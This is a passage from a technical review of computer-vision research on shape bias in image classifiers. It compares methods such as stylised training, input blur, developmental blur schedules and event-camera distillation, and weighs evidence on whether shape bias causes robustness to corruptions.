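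Geirhos and colleagues argue that detection improved because bounding boxes follow the outlines of objects, which should favour a network that represents shape. If so, the network trained only on stylised images should have gained the most, unless its weaker features for photographs cancelled the benefit. More varied training images and more training are simpler explanations. The fine-tuned network had made many more passes through its training data than the ordinary ResNet-50, and no control network received the same extra training on photographs. The 0.6-point gain on ImageNet in particular is small enough to have come from the extra training.

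### What networks learn from stylised images

Joint training helps a network recognize objects from their contours. Kihara and colleagues' jointly trained ResNet-34 correctly classified 30.8% of ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 23.7% for an ordinary ResNet-34. On edge maps computed from photographs, it classified 25.8% correctly, compared with 10.8%. Its accuracy on ImageNet was only 1.7 percentage points lower.

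There is less evidence that such networks use the arrangement of an object's parts. When Kihara and colleagues shuffled squares of ordinary photographs, the jointly trained network lost accuracy at about the same rate as the ordinary one, possibly because it had learned to use texture in photographs, where texture still predicts the class, and contours in pictures that look painted. Nothing in joint training discourages a network from learning a separate rule for each kind of picture.

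Lu and colleagues tested networks on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as market stalls, together form the shape of a cat or a teapot. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on stylised images did so in 14.3%. The second network's features still grouped the pictures by scene rather than by shape. Similarly, training on stylised images barely improved the score on the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues. A network with a shape bias of 81% can therefore still be poor at recognising overall configuration.

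### Raising the score without training

Blurring the test images can raise a classifier's shape bias about as much as retraining the network. Wolff and colleagues applied a blur of 3 pixels to the images given to an ordinary ResNet-101 and measured a shape bias of 80%, about the same as Geirhos and colleagues obtained by training a ResNet-50 on stylised images. The blur removes much of the texture before the network receives the image, but it doesn't change how the network would classify a sharp photograph.

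Wolff and colleagues set out to explain why Imagen, a text-to-image model, classified images so much like people, with a shape bias of 99%. Other researchers had suggested that learning to generate images was the cause, but Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which discards fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the input of their OpenCLIP model to that size and enlarged it again, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. A blur of 2.5 pixels raised it to 96%.

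They also measured whether the model and people made errors on the same images. If $p_{obs}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{exp}$ the share expected by chance from their accuracies, the error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Suppose a model and a person are each right on 80% of images. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If they agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. With the 2.5-pixel blur, the OpenCLIP model's consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people.

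This is evidence beyond the conflict score that blurred input makes the model behave more like people. It isn't evidence of greater robustness, because the blur also lowered accuracy on the distorted images, to the human average of 72%. Wolff and colleagues point out that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because a model cannot share people's errors on images it classifies correctly.

The blur result is a baseline for the other methods. If a trained network has a higher shape bias but does no better on anything else, its training may have achieved no more than a blur filter would.

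### Rewarding both cues

Stylized-ImageNet treats texture as noise. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, kept it as a useful cue. They made conflict images out of training photographs, such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, and gave each one a mixed label. If $\gamma$ is the weight on the shape class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{shape} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{texture}$$

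where each term is the usual classification loss for that class. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a network minimises the loss by giving the chimpanzee a probability of 80% and the lemon 20%, so it has to recognise both. A ResNet-152 trained in this way gained 1.2 points on ImageNet and 5.2 on ImageNet-A.

The conflict score is a poor summary of such a network because it counts only the top answer. A network that had learned the 80:20 split perfectly would score 100% on images like those it trained on, and one that had learned a 40:60 split would score 0%, even though both networks recognise both cues. The gains in accuracy are better evidence that the method works, but shape may not be the reason for them, because mixing images and labels can improve a network in general, as CutMix does.

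Another approach limits what each layer passes on, without changing the images or labels. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2023) kept only the strongest activations in a layer and set the rest to zero. This could favour distinctive parts over the many weaker responses that a uniform surface produces. The conflict score rose, but Doshi and colleagues found that networks of this kind solved few, if any, more visual anagrams than ordinary networks. The higher score may therefore reflect fewer texture answers more than better recognition of whole objects.

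### A training schedule modelled on infant vision

Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and turned them into a training schedule, the developmental visual diet. At each simulated age, every training image passes through three steps. The first is a blur whose width in pixels depends on the image width $w$ and the visual acuity $v$ at that age. Their formula simplifies to

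$$\sigma_{blur} = \frac{w}{750\,v}$$

For an image 224 pixels wide, adult acuity of 20/20 ($v = 1$) gives a blur of 0.3 pixels, and an acuity of 20/600 ($v = 1/30$) gives a blur of 9 pixels. The second step mixes the image with a grey copy of itself, and the share of the colour image grows with age.

The third step simulates poor contrast sensitivity by deleting every frequency component below a power threshold. If $P_{max}$ is the power of the strongest component, $C_t$ the contrast sensitivity at age $t$ in months, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ two constants, the threshold is

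$$T_t = \frac{P_{max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}$$

With $C_t = 0$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, the step deletes every component with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest component's power. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the step keeps every component.

The three versions of the schedule, with shape biases of 70%, 83% and 90% on ecoset, differ mainly in how fast the simulated child ages. In the mildest, each pass through the data adds four months, so the images reach adult quality after 75 of the 300 passes. In the strongest, each pass adds one month, so they take all 300 passes to reach it. Only the mildest version gained accuracy, probably because it left the most time for training on sharp images, although the versions also differ in $\beta$ and $\lambda$.

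Lu and colleagues chose these versions from a larger set based on their accuracy and cue-conflict scores on a smaller dataset. Selection therefore partly explains the high conflict scores, although they stayed high on ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning. IllusionBench is a more independent test. The strongest version, trained on ImageNet, identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of the pictures, and the mildest in 16.4%. The strongest also identified the scene in only 20% of the pictures, compared with about 60% for most other models.

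This is the best evidence from any of these methods that training can improve the use of overall configuration. It would be stronger with a control that tests an ordinary network on blurred versions of the pictures. A hidden shape made of market stalls is a coarse pattern under a lot of fine detail, so blurring might also help an ordinary network find it more often, as Wolff and colleagues found for conflict images.

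The middle version was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on images severely degraded by noise, blur or weather effects. The improvement on blurred images is unsurprising because the schedule includes blur. The schedule doesn't include noise, but a network trained without weak frequency components may have learned to ignore the frequency bands where noise does the most damage. Greater reliance on shape could explain these improvements, but they could also have occurred without it.

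### Learning from a camera that records edges

Kihara and colleagues trained a classifier with the help of recordings from an event camera, which captures mostly edges. The recordings came from an existing dataset, made by pointing such a camera at ImageNet photographs on a monitor, so each recording has a matching photograph. A ResNet-34 already trained on the recordings served as the teacher, and a new ResNet-34, the student, learned from the photographs.

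The student's loss has two parts. One is the ordinary loss for the correct label, and the other measures how far its class probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{label} + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathcal{L}_{teacher}$$

Before computing the second part, the method divides both networks' scores by the temperature $T = 3$. If the teacher's scores for "cat" and "fox" differ by 3, this reduces the odds between them from about 20 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. The student then learns which classes the edge-based teacher scores similarly. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the two parts have weights of 0.8 and 1.8, so the teacher has a large influence.

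Shape bias rose from 21.2% to 37.5%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The teacher was right on only 48.4% of its recordings, which may explain part of the drop. The drop varied widely with the architecture, from 3.1 points for ConvNeXt-Base to 10.7 for ResNet-50 and 13.1 for VGG-16.

Accuracy on sketches rose by 4.4 points, but the gain shrank to 2.0 points when the team retrained both networks with a stronger modern training recipe. On corrupted images, the student did better than the ordinary network under fog and JPEG compression, about the same or worse under noise, and worse under severe pixelation, which breaks up edges.

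Kihara and colleagues also trained other ResNet-34s and ran the same tests on them, so their comparison of methods is the fairest available. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Training of ResNet-34 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2 | 73.9 | 23.7 |
| Labels and a teacher trained on computed edge maps | 27.0 | 71.2 | 27.9 |
| Labels and the event-camera teacher | 37.5 | 69.7 | 28.1 |
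| Photographs and stylised images | 42.8 | 72.2 | 30.8 |
| The event-camera teacher alone | 48.7 | 53.5 | 24.5 |

The edge-map teacher produced nearly the same sketch accuracy as the event-camera teacher, but a shape bias 10 points lower. Learning from the event-camera teacher alone gave the highest shape bias in the table and barely improved sketch accuracy, although the network's low overall accuracy makes that result harder to interpret. Adversarial training raised shape bias further still, to 57.2%, but left sketch accuracy below that of the ordinary network. In this group, higher shape bias does not reliably mean higher sketch accuracy.

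### Changing the network itself

Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, added a branch to ResNet-50 that penalises it for encoding surface detail. During training, each photograph either stays as it is or receives blur, speckle noise or a colour change. The branch tries to tell from the network's last convolutional features which of the four happened. The rest of the network learns to classify the object while making the branch fail. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the main network and $\eta$ for the size of a training step, the update is

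$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{class}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{branch}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The minus sign inside the brackets reverses the branch's training signal. Features that don't reveal whether an image is blurred cannot depend much on details that blur destroys, so the penalty indirectly discourages reliance on fine texture. It might not affect reliance on coarse texture, such as a zebra's stripes.

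The network also classifies differently, using five stored prototypes for each class. Each prototype is a list of numbers that represents a typical part. The network measures how similar the local features at every position in the image are to each prototype, then averages the similarities from only the most similar half of the positions. Much of the background should therefore drop out of the average.

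The team trained on ten classes and tested on 450 conflict images whose shapes and textures both came from those classes. Shape answers rose from 19.1% to 29.8%, and texture answers fell from 55.1% to 29.7%. Shape bias, usually calculated as shape answers divided by shape and texture answers combined, rose from 26% to 50%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 99.1% to 98.2%, though telling ten broad classes apart is easy.

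The separate figures are less encouraging than the ratio because texture answers fell by 25 points while shape answers rose by only 11, so more than half of the lost texture answers became answers that matched neither cue. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues also found that with heavy speckle noise on the conflict images, the new network gave 48.1% shape answers and the ordinary one 34.9%, but the new network had been trained with speckle noise. At a moderate noise level, the ordinary ResNet-50 gave 40.9% shape answers without retraining, more than twice its share on clean images.

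It is also unclear which component raised shape bias. The branch without prototypes raised it only to 28%. The version with prototypes but no branch scored 21%, but that version came from the warm-up phase, when the main network's weights were frozen. A fair comparison would train the prototype network for the full schedule on the same altered photographs, with the reversed signal switched off. Hermann and colleagues had found that blur, noise and colour distortion raise shape bias by themselves.

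A much cheaper change needs no new training of the convolutional layers. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, widened the pooling step of a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. A pooling window 3 positions wide normally takes the largest of three neighbouring values. With a dilation of $d$, it skips positions and covers a width of

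$$2d + 1$$

so a dilation of 2 stretches it from 3 positions to 5. Each later unit then draws on a slightly wider area. The team froze all the convolutional weights and trained only the final layer, on six small datasets.

Accuracy improved on two of the six datasets, by 1.7 points on traffic signs and 0.5 on silhouettes. It fell by 0.9 points on sketches, 1.6 on anime faces, 3.7 on textures and 12.8 on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues recommend the change only for datasets dominated by shape, which they identify by smoothing each image and measuring how similar it stays to the original. Four of the six datasets pass their threshold of 0.8, but the change improved accuracy on only two of those four.

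They did not run a cue-conflict test, and the pattern of gains and losses is weak evidence of a shift to shape. Changing the pooling gives every later layer input it was not trained on, which could harm any fine distinction. A network that Iwata and Okuda had earlier trained on ImageNet with dilated convolutions did better, gaining 3.1 points on sketches and 4.3 on anime faces, but it lost 26.5 points on dog breeds. Wider filters may well favour shape when the network can learn to use them.

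### Comparing the methods

The next table collects the results. Shape bias and accuracy are percentages, before and after the change.

| Method | Network | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary images | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised images only | ResNet-50 | 22 → 81 | 76.1 → 60.2 | Hidden shapes 8.7 → 14.3 |
| Photographs and stylised images | ResNet-34 | 21 → 43 | 73.9 → 72.2 | Sketches 23.7 → 30.8 |
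| Developmental diet, mildest | ResNet-50, ecoset | 34 → 70 | 63.0 → 65.0 | Hidden shapes 8.7 → 16.4 (trained on ImageNet) |
| Developmental diet, middle | ResNet-50, ecoset | 34 → 83 | 63.0 → 58.7 | About twice the accuracy under severe noise and blur |
| Event-camera teacher | ResNet-34 | 21 → 38 | 73.9 → 69.7 | Sketches 23.7 → 28.1 |
| Texture penalty and prototypes | ResNet-50, ten classes | 26 → 50 | 99.1 → 98.2 | Only conflict images with added noise |
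| Wider pooling | ResNeXt-50 | not measured | Dogs 71.5 → 58.7 | Traffic signs 84.7 → 86.4 |
| Blurred input | OpenCLIP | 60 → 96 | not reported | Distorted images 78 → 72 |

The shape-bias column can't be used to rank the methods, because the starting points range from 21% to 60% and the networks were trained on different images. The texture-penalty network also classified images into ten categories, while most of the others used sixteen.

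Lu and colleagues also calculate the score differently. They report the median of the shape biases for the 16 categories, whereas the original formula pools all the answers. A network with a shape bias of 90% in nine categories and 10% in the other seven would have a median of 90%, but its pooled score would be 55% if every category contributed the same number of answers. The diet's scores could therefore be higher or lower under the original formula.

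The only evidence that the texture penalty makes a network rely more on shape comes from conflict images. Results on sketches support the same claim for joint training on stylised images and for the event-camera teacher, and results on hidden shapes support it for the strongest developmental diet. But even these methods change several things at once, including how much blur, colour variation or unusual imagery a network is exposed to in training, and any of those could improve its performance on unfamiliar images without changing how it uses shape.

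## Controlled experiments on whether shape bias causes robustness

Training that raises shape bias usually changes other things about a network too, so any gain in robustness has more than one possible cause. The best-known gain came when Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs together with Stylized-ImageNet, in which texture no longer predicts the class. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. The training data contained none of the 15 corruptions. The error fell for 13 of them, for example from 79.8 to 66.2 for Gaussian noise, and rose slightly for zoom blur and brightness changes.

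Geirhos and colleagues attributed robustness to shape bias, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily distort local textures while an object's shape stays relatively stable. They suggested that reliance on shape also explains why people cope so well with distorted images.

### A rival explanation

Stylisation may simply be strong data augmentation. A network that sees objects in thousands of colour schemes and kinds of brushwork has to learn to ignore such variation, and noise or frost may be more of the same. In that case, stylised training would raise shape bias and robustness separately:

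$$\text{stylised images} \to \text{shape bias} \to \text{robustness} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{shape bias} \leftarrow \text{stylised images} \to \text{robustness}$$

The original figures fit both accounts. The network with a measured shape bias of 81% was trained only on stylised images, and its corruption error of 77.3 was slightly worse than the ordinary network's. The network whose corruption error fell to 69.3 has no published shape bias.

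The score of 77.3 is not good evidence against shape bias either. The network trained only on stylised images was far less accurate than the ordinary one on clean photographs but almost as accurate on corrupted ones, so corruption reduced its accuracy less. The result also varied a lot with the type of corruption. Its error was about 10 points lower than the ordinary network's for the three kinds of noise, but 14 points higher for defocus blur and 12 points higher for JPEG compression. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it performs badly on blurred images because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network relies on sharp edges.

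### Separating edges from style

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two accounts by raising shape bias without stylisation. They used 25,784 training images from 20 random ImageNet classes. An edge detector turned each photograph into white contours on black, which removed the texture without adding a painting style.

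They trained six ResNet-18s on different combinations of photographs, edge maps and style transfer. For one, they applied painting styles to the edge maps. For another, they laid these stylised edges over the original photographs, averaging the two images pixel by pixel. Except for the network trained only on ordinary photographs, each network trained first on its altered images and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All six reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in their accuracy on corrupted images do not come from differences in general accuracy.

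The table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their accuracy averaged over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at all severities. The shape bias column is the usual ratio, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Training images | Shape choices | Texture choices | Shape bias (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
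| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edges over photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training on edges produced more shape choices than training on stylised images (46 against 34) but much lower accuracy on corrupted images (62.0% against 77.6%). The network trained on stylised edges overlaid on photographs was the most accurate, though it produced only 22 shape choices. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that style variation accounts for the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

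The edge network is more shape-biased than the stylised network only if bias is measured by the number of shape choices. By the usual ratio, the stylised network is more shape-biased, at 94% against 75%, because it almost never answered by texture. Part of the edge network's lead in shape choices also comes from style randomisation, an extra training step that replaces the mean and spread of a photograph's feature maps with random values. On a larger set of 400 conflict images, the edge network chose shape 193 times with this step and 155 times without it, while the stylised network chose shape 156 times with it and 144 times without.

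Two other comparisons hold however shape bias is measured. Edge training raised shape bias from 22% to 75% by the usual ratio, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by 2.7 points. Training on photographs overlaid with stylised edges produced a lower shape bias, by either measure, than training on stylised photographs, but at least as much robustness. Higher shape bias was therefore not enough to improve robustness, and the most robust network was not the most shape-biased.

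The edge network classified edge maps with 77.9% accuracy, against 18.5% for the plain network, and it also depended more on layout in photographs. This suggests that it did not simply go back to texture when shown photographs. When the team cut photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the squares, the edge network classified 34% of them correctly and the plain network 67%, both without style randomisation. All the networks in this comparison had classified the intact photographs correctly.

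The main results also appeared in other networks. In ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 with different normalisation, edge training produced roughly two to three times as many shape choices as plain training and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 0.5 to 7 points. Training on edge maps before stylised photographs raised the number of shape choices and lowered corruption accuracy every time. The same happened with 200 classes, where shape choices rose from 273 to 337 out of 880 and corruption accuracy fell from 52.4% to 47.7%. The small lead of stylised edges over stylised photographs did not carry over to the other four networks, where stylised edges did slightly worse.

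The paintings do not seem to matter much, since taking the styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well. The balance between edges and photographs mattered more, as accuracy dropped when either dominated. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that training works best on images that vary a lot in appearance but still resemble photographs.

These results do not establish that shape bias is a mere by-product. Edge training could improve robustness through shape bias but reduce it in another way, because a network that depends on thin contours may do worse when noise adds false edges or blur erases real ones. The experiment measures only the net effect. It does rule out the simple version of the original claim, that raising shape bias by any means makes a network robust to corruption.

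### Retuning the normalisation layers

Mummadi and colleagues also asked whether an ordinary network lacks robust features or has them and gives them little weight. They used its normalisation layers, which rescale the values in the feature maps. If $x$ is a value, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values it is normalised with, the output is

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

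Each feature map has its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which are set during training. A large $\gamma$ amplifies a feature and a small one weakens it. The team froze all the filters of the plain network and retrained only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ on images with one kind of corruption.

Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%, on speckle noise from 61.3% to 82.7% and on frost from 66.6% to 81.0%. When the network was retuned on stylised photographs instead, its shape choices rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The team concludes that ordinary training produces both shape-based features and robust ones but gives them little weight. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that the shape class can be read from the hidden layers of networks that classify by texture.

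Each network was tested on the same corruption it had trained on, so these gains are not robustness in the usual sense. Retuning can also do more than strengthen or weaken existing features. Changing $\beta$ alters which values fall below zero, where the next step removes them, so later layers can receive new combinations of features. Retuning a network with random filters in the same way would show how much of the gain depends on features learned from photographs.

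The experiment also leaves open whether shape bias causes robustness. The published figures give corruption accuracy only after retuning on corruptions, and shape choices only after retuning on stylised images. If retuning for blur also raised shape bias, or retuning on stylised images also improved accuracy under blur, shape bias and robustness to blur might depend on the same features.

### When shape is the less reliable cue

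An average over 15 corruptions can hide cases where shape is a worse cue than texture. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, using 64 animal classes and 64 classes of man-made objects. They trained ResNet-50s either on images reduced to shape, such as edge maps, or on images reduced to texture by shuffling small squares.

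On corrupted images of man-made objects, the networks trained on shape reached 34% accuracy and those trained on texture reached 19%. For animals, the networks trained on texture did slightly better, at 28% against 25%. Any benefit from shape bias may therefore depend on which classes a test set contains.

Qiu and colleagues then trained two networks on all 128 classes, one with shape versions of half the images and the other with shuffled versions. They repeated the comparison with AugMix, which applies random chains of simple alterations and penalises the network if its predictions change. They trained one AugMix network with colour changes, which leave outlines intact, and the other with shifts, shears and rotations, which leave surfaces mostly intact. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the corruptions.

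| Corruption | Shape versions | Shuffled versions | AugMix, colour changes | AugMix, spatial changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 45.6 | 41.3 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 23.4 | 52.7 | 43.0 |
| Snow | 39.5 | 28.3 | 47.6 | 45.5 |
| Contrast | 41.7 | 39.2 | 68.9 | 45.1 |
| Motion blur | 45.1 | 46.1 | 50.9 | 66.9 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 64.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 69.6 |

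The networks trained to favour shape did better on average, but worse on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which warps the image. In the first pair, the differences for motion blur and defocus blur were one point or less, so only some of these reversals are convincing. Qiu and colleagues argue that the reversals occur because blur and warping change shape more than texture. That is plausible for warping but less obvious for blur, which removes fine texture first. The shuffled squares were up to 56 pixels wide, so the "texture" network could also have learned local shapes that survive blur.

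Qiu and colleagues mention another explanation, which is that the training images resemble the test images. The colour changes in AugMix include automatic contrast adjustment, which probably helps directly with the contrast corruption. Rotating or shearing an image recalculates its pixels and may blur it slightly. If similarity is the explanation, the table would show which alterations prepare a network for which corruptions, and shape and texture would be convenient labels for the two groups.

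AugMix with its full set of alterations averaged 61.5%, better than either half alone. The team's own method adjusted the weight of shape and texture features for each image. Its corruption error was 57.4, compared with 60.7 for a network with the same structure but no such specialisation. For blurred images, it gave the most weight to texture. A fixed preference for either cue seems less useful than the ability to switch between them.

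### Gains on style, losses on noise

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, compared many more ways of altering the training images, 39 in all. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each augmentation, then tested it on five sets of images that change style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and twelve that degrade the image with noise, blur and similar effects.

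Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the style sets and worse on the degraded ones. Of the augmentations, darkening the images helped most overall, followed by distorting them along a grid and shifting them sideways. Shifting raised accuracy from 43.0% to 46.8% on the degraded sets and from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style sets. Adding a wavy distortion made the average worse than no augmentation.

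Shape bias and the style score are partly linked by construction, because the cue-conflict images used to calculate shape bias are also one of the five style sets. If the shape class counts as the correct answer there, as is usual, a network that gives more shape answers automatically gets a higher style score. The comparison with the ordinary network is also uneven, because each augmented training set was twice as large as the original. The result is a correlation, like the comparisons across 48 ResNet-50s in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, because each augmentation changes much more than shape bias. Still, the decline in performance on degraded images is evidence against the claim that higher shape bias generally improves robustness.

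Kihara and colleagues show the same split between sketches and noise more directly, because they trained one architecture, ResNet-34, in several ways. Besides the edge-map teacher, they used a teacher trained on the differences between two altered grey versions of the same photograph, a rough imitation of an event camera. The last column gives how many percentage points each network lost when they added noise near the highest frequency an image can contain.

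| Training of ResNet-34 | Sketch accuracy (%) | Points lost to fine noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7 | 29.6 |
| Edge-map teacher | 27.9 | 35.5 |
| Difference-image teacher | 20.5 | 10.7 |
| Photographs and stylised images | 30.8 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial training | 21.3 | 1.5 |

The edge-map teacher made the network better at recognising sketches but more vulnerable to fine noise, and the difference-image teacher did the opposite. Because one kind of robustness can improve while the other gets worse, it is unlikely that both depend on a single preference for shape. Stylised training improved both, as one would expect if it changes several things at once.

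### A transformer and images with surviving edges

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested a different prediction, that a shape-biased network should classify an image better than a texture-biased one if the image keeps some of its edges but loses its texture. Borji made several altered versions of each of a set of small CIFAR-10 photographs. Each version differed from the original by at least a set amount, but a trained convolutional network still classified it correctly. As this minimum difference grew, the surface statistics soon bore no resemblance to the original's, while some of the edges survived.

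Borji then showed the altered images to a second convolutional network and to a small vision transformer, a type of network that earlier studies had found to be more shape-biased. Because the transformer was less accurate on clean images, he divided each network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones. For all but the smallest changes, the transformer's ratio was 0.08 to 0.11 lower than the convolutional network's. Borji concludes that shape bias does not help a network use the surviving edges.

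This is weak evidence about shape. Borji inferred the transformer's shape bias from studies of other, mostly much larger transformers, and a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10 may not share it. The altered images also contain patterns that keep one convolutional network confident. A second convolutional network may respond to some of the same patterns, which would give it an advantage unrelated to edges.

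It is also unclear how much shape information the images retained. At a moderate level of change, where the original texture statistics had already disappeared, a network trained only on edge maps classified 19% of images correctly, compared with 10% expected by chance. Five people correctly identified 63% of the images at that level, so something recognisable remained, but only 8% at the highest level. A fairer test would use images that people can still recognise easily and that no network helped to create.

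### The best case for shape

Supporters of the original claim can reply that most of these experiments test the wrong kind of shift. Shape should help most when texture disappears and the outline survives, as in a sketch. Noise and blur damage both cues, so they are a poor test of the idea. *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior* itself contains some of the best evidence for this reply. In its comparison of training methods, Stylized-ImageNet raised accuracy on sketches from 25.0% to 43.4%, while AugMix reached 36.4%, but AugMix did slightly better on corrupted images. If stylisation were only a strong general augmentation, it is not obvious why it would beat AugMix on sketches but not on corrupted images.

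Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that the paintings used for stylisation include styles that also occur among the sketches and renditions, so the network may simply be familiar with them. That doesn't explain the 4.2-point gain on sketches by the network with the edge-map teacher, which trained only on photographs. But that network also became less sensitive to colour, which could help with black-and-white drawings whether or not it uses shape.

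A second reply is that edge maps are an artificial way to teach shape. People can recognise a cat in a line drawing or a photograph without separate training for each, using outlines, parts and the arrangement of the parts together. Noise may break the contours found by an edge detector while leaving the cat visible to a person. The edge network of Mummadi and colleagues may therefore have learned a fragile form of shape that does not improve robustness, while a more human-like form might.

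This is a fair objection, and none of the experiments rules it out. But it also weakens the original claim, because stylised training is artificial too and hardly improves recognition of how parts are arranged. If only a more human-like use of shape makes a classifier robust, the improvement from 76.7 to 69.3 needs another explanation.

Newer work often has the same ambiguity. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) studies networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It reports that stylised training raised a convolutional network's shape bias by more than 30 points, and it also examines the corruption robustness of networks trained this way. But stylisation both varies the appearance of the scenes and weakens the texture cue, so either effect could explain any gain in robustness. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) still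 presents shape bias as a way to improve corruption robustness.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would change how much a network relies on shape while keeping the rest of its training the same. The images are the hardest part to hold fixed, because edge maps, stylised pictures and blurred photographs all expose the network to new kinds of images. One solution is to train two copies of a network on the same conflict images but with different labels. A chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, for example, could be labelled "chimpanzee" for one copy and "lemon" for the other. Both copies would be exposed to the same colours, blur and brushwork equally often.

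The copies would also need the same starting weights, number of training steps and ordinary photographs, and they would have to reach similar accuracy on clean images. Training several pairs, each pair starting from its own random weights, would show how much the results vary by chance. Labels split between shape and texture could produce intermediate levels of reliance on shape. If relying on shape causes robustness, accuracy on the new images should rise with each increase in that reliance.

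The researchers would then have to confirm that the copies differ in how they use shape in ordinary photographs, since a network can learn one rule for photographs and another for conflict images. The conflict score could not establish this, because Wolff and colleagues found that blurring the test images raises it without any change to the network. Shuffled photographs and visual anagrams would be better checks. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) proposes another check, which tests a network on versions of a dataset that each keep only certain cues.

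The experiment would need separate results for sketches, renditions, noise and blur. If the copy trained on shape labels did better on all four, the original claim would be right. If it did better only on sketches and renditions, shape would matter where texture is missing but would not explain robustness to corruption. If the two copies did equally well on all four, the varied images would probably explain the improvement, as Mummadi and colleagues argue.

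## Comparisons across many trained models

Researchers can also look for a link between shape bias and robustness by testing networks that are already trained. Such a survey covers far more training methods than one experiment can. Its weakness is that the networks differ in many ways besides their use of shape.

### One architecture, 48 ways of training

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper tested 48 ResNet-50s that learned from ImageNet alone and differed only in training method. Fifteen came from a series on adversarial training. Twelve used data augmentation, ten used modern training recipes, six used self-supervised training and three used stylised images. The other two were the original ResNet-50 and a network whose filters kept their random starting weights.

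They measured four kinds of generalisation. In-distribution accuracy was the average over the ImageNet validation images, a relabelled version of them and a newer set collected in the same way. They tested robustness on two sets of corrupted images and ImageNet-A, and what they call concepts on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. The fourth kind was accuracy under adversarial attack.

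For each kind, they ranked the networks once by shape bias and once by accuracy, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s positions in the two rankings, and there are $n$ networks and no ties,

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A trend that rises and then falls can give a value near 0.

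Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy. When adversarially trained networks were excluded, its only other correlation was a moderate positive one with concepts. A smaller set of vision transformers trained only on ImageNet gave similar results. The table lists five of the 48 networks, with all figures in per cent.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
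|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 28.4 |
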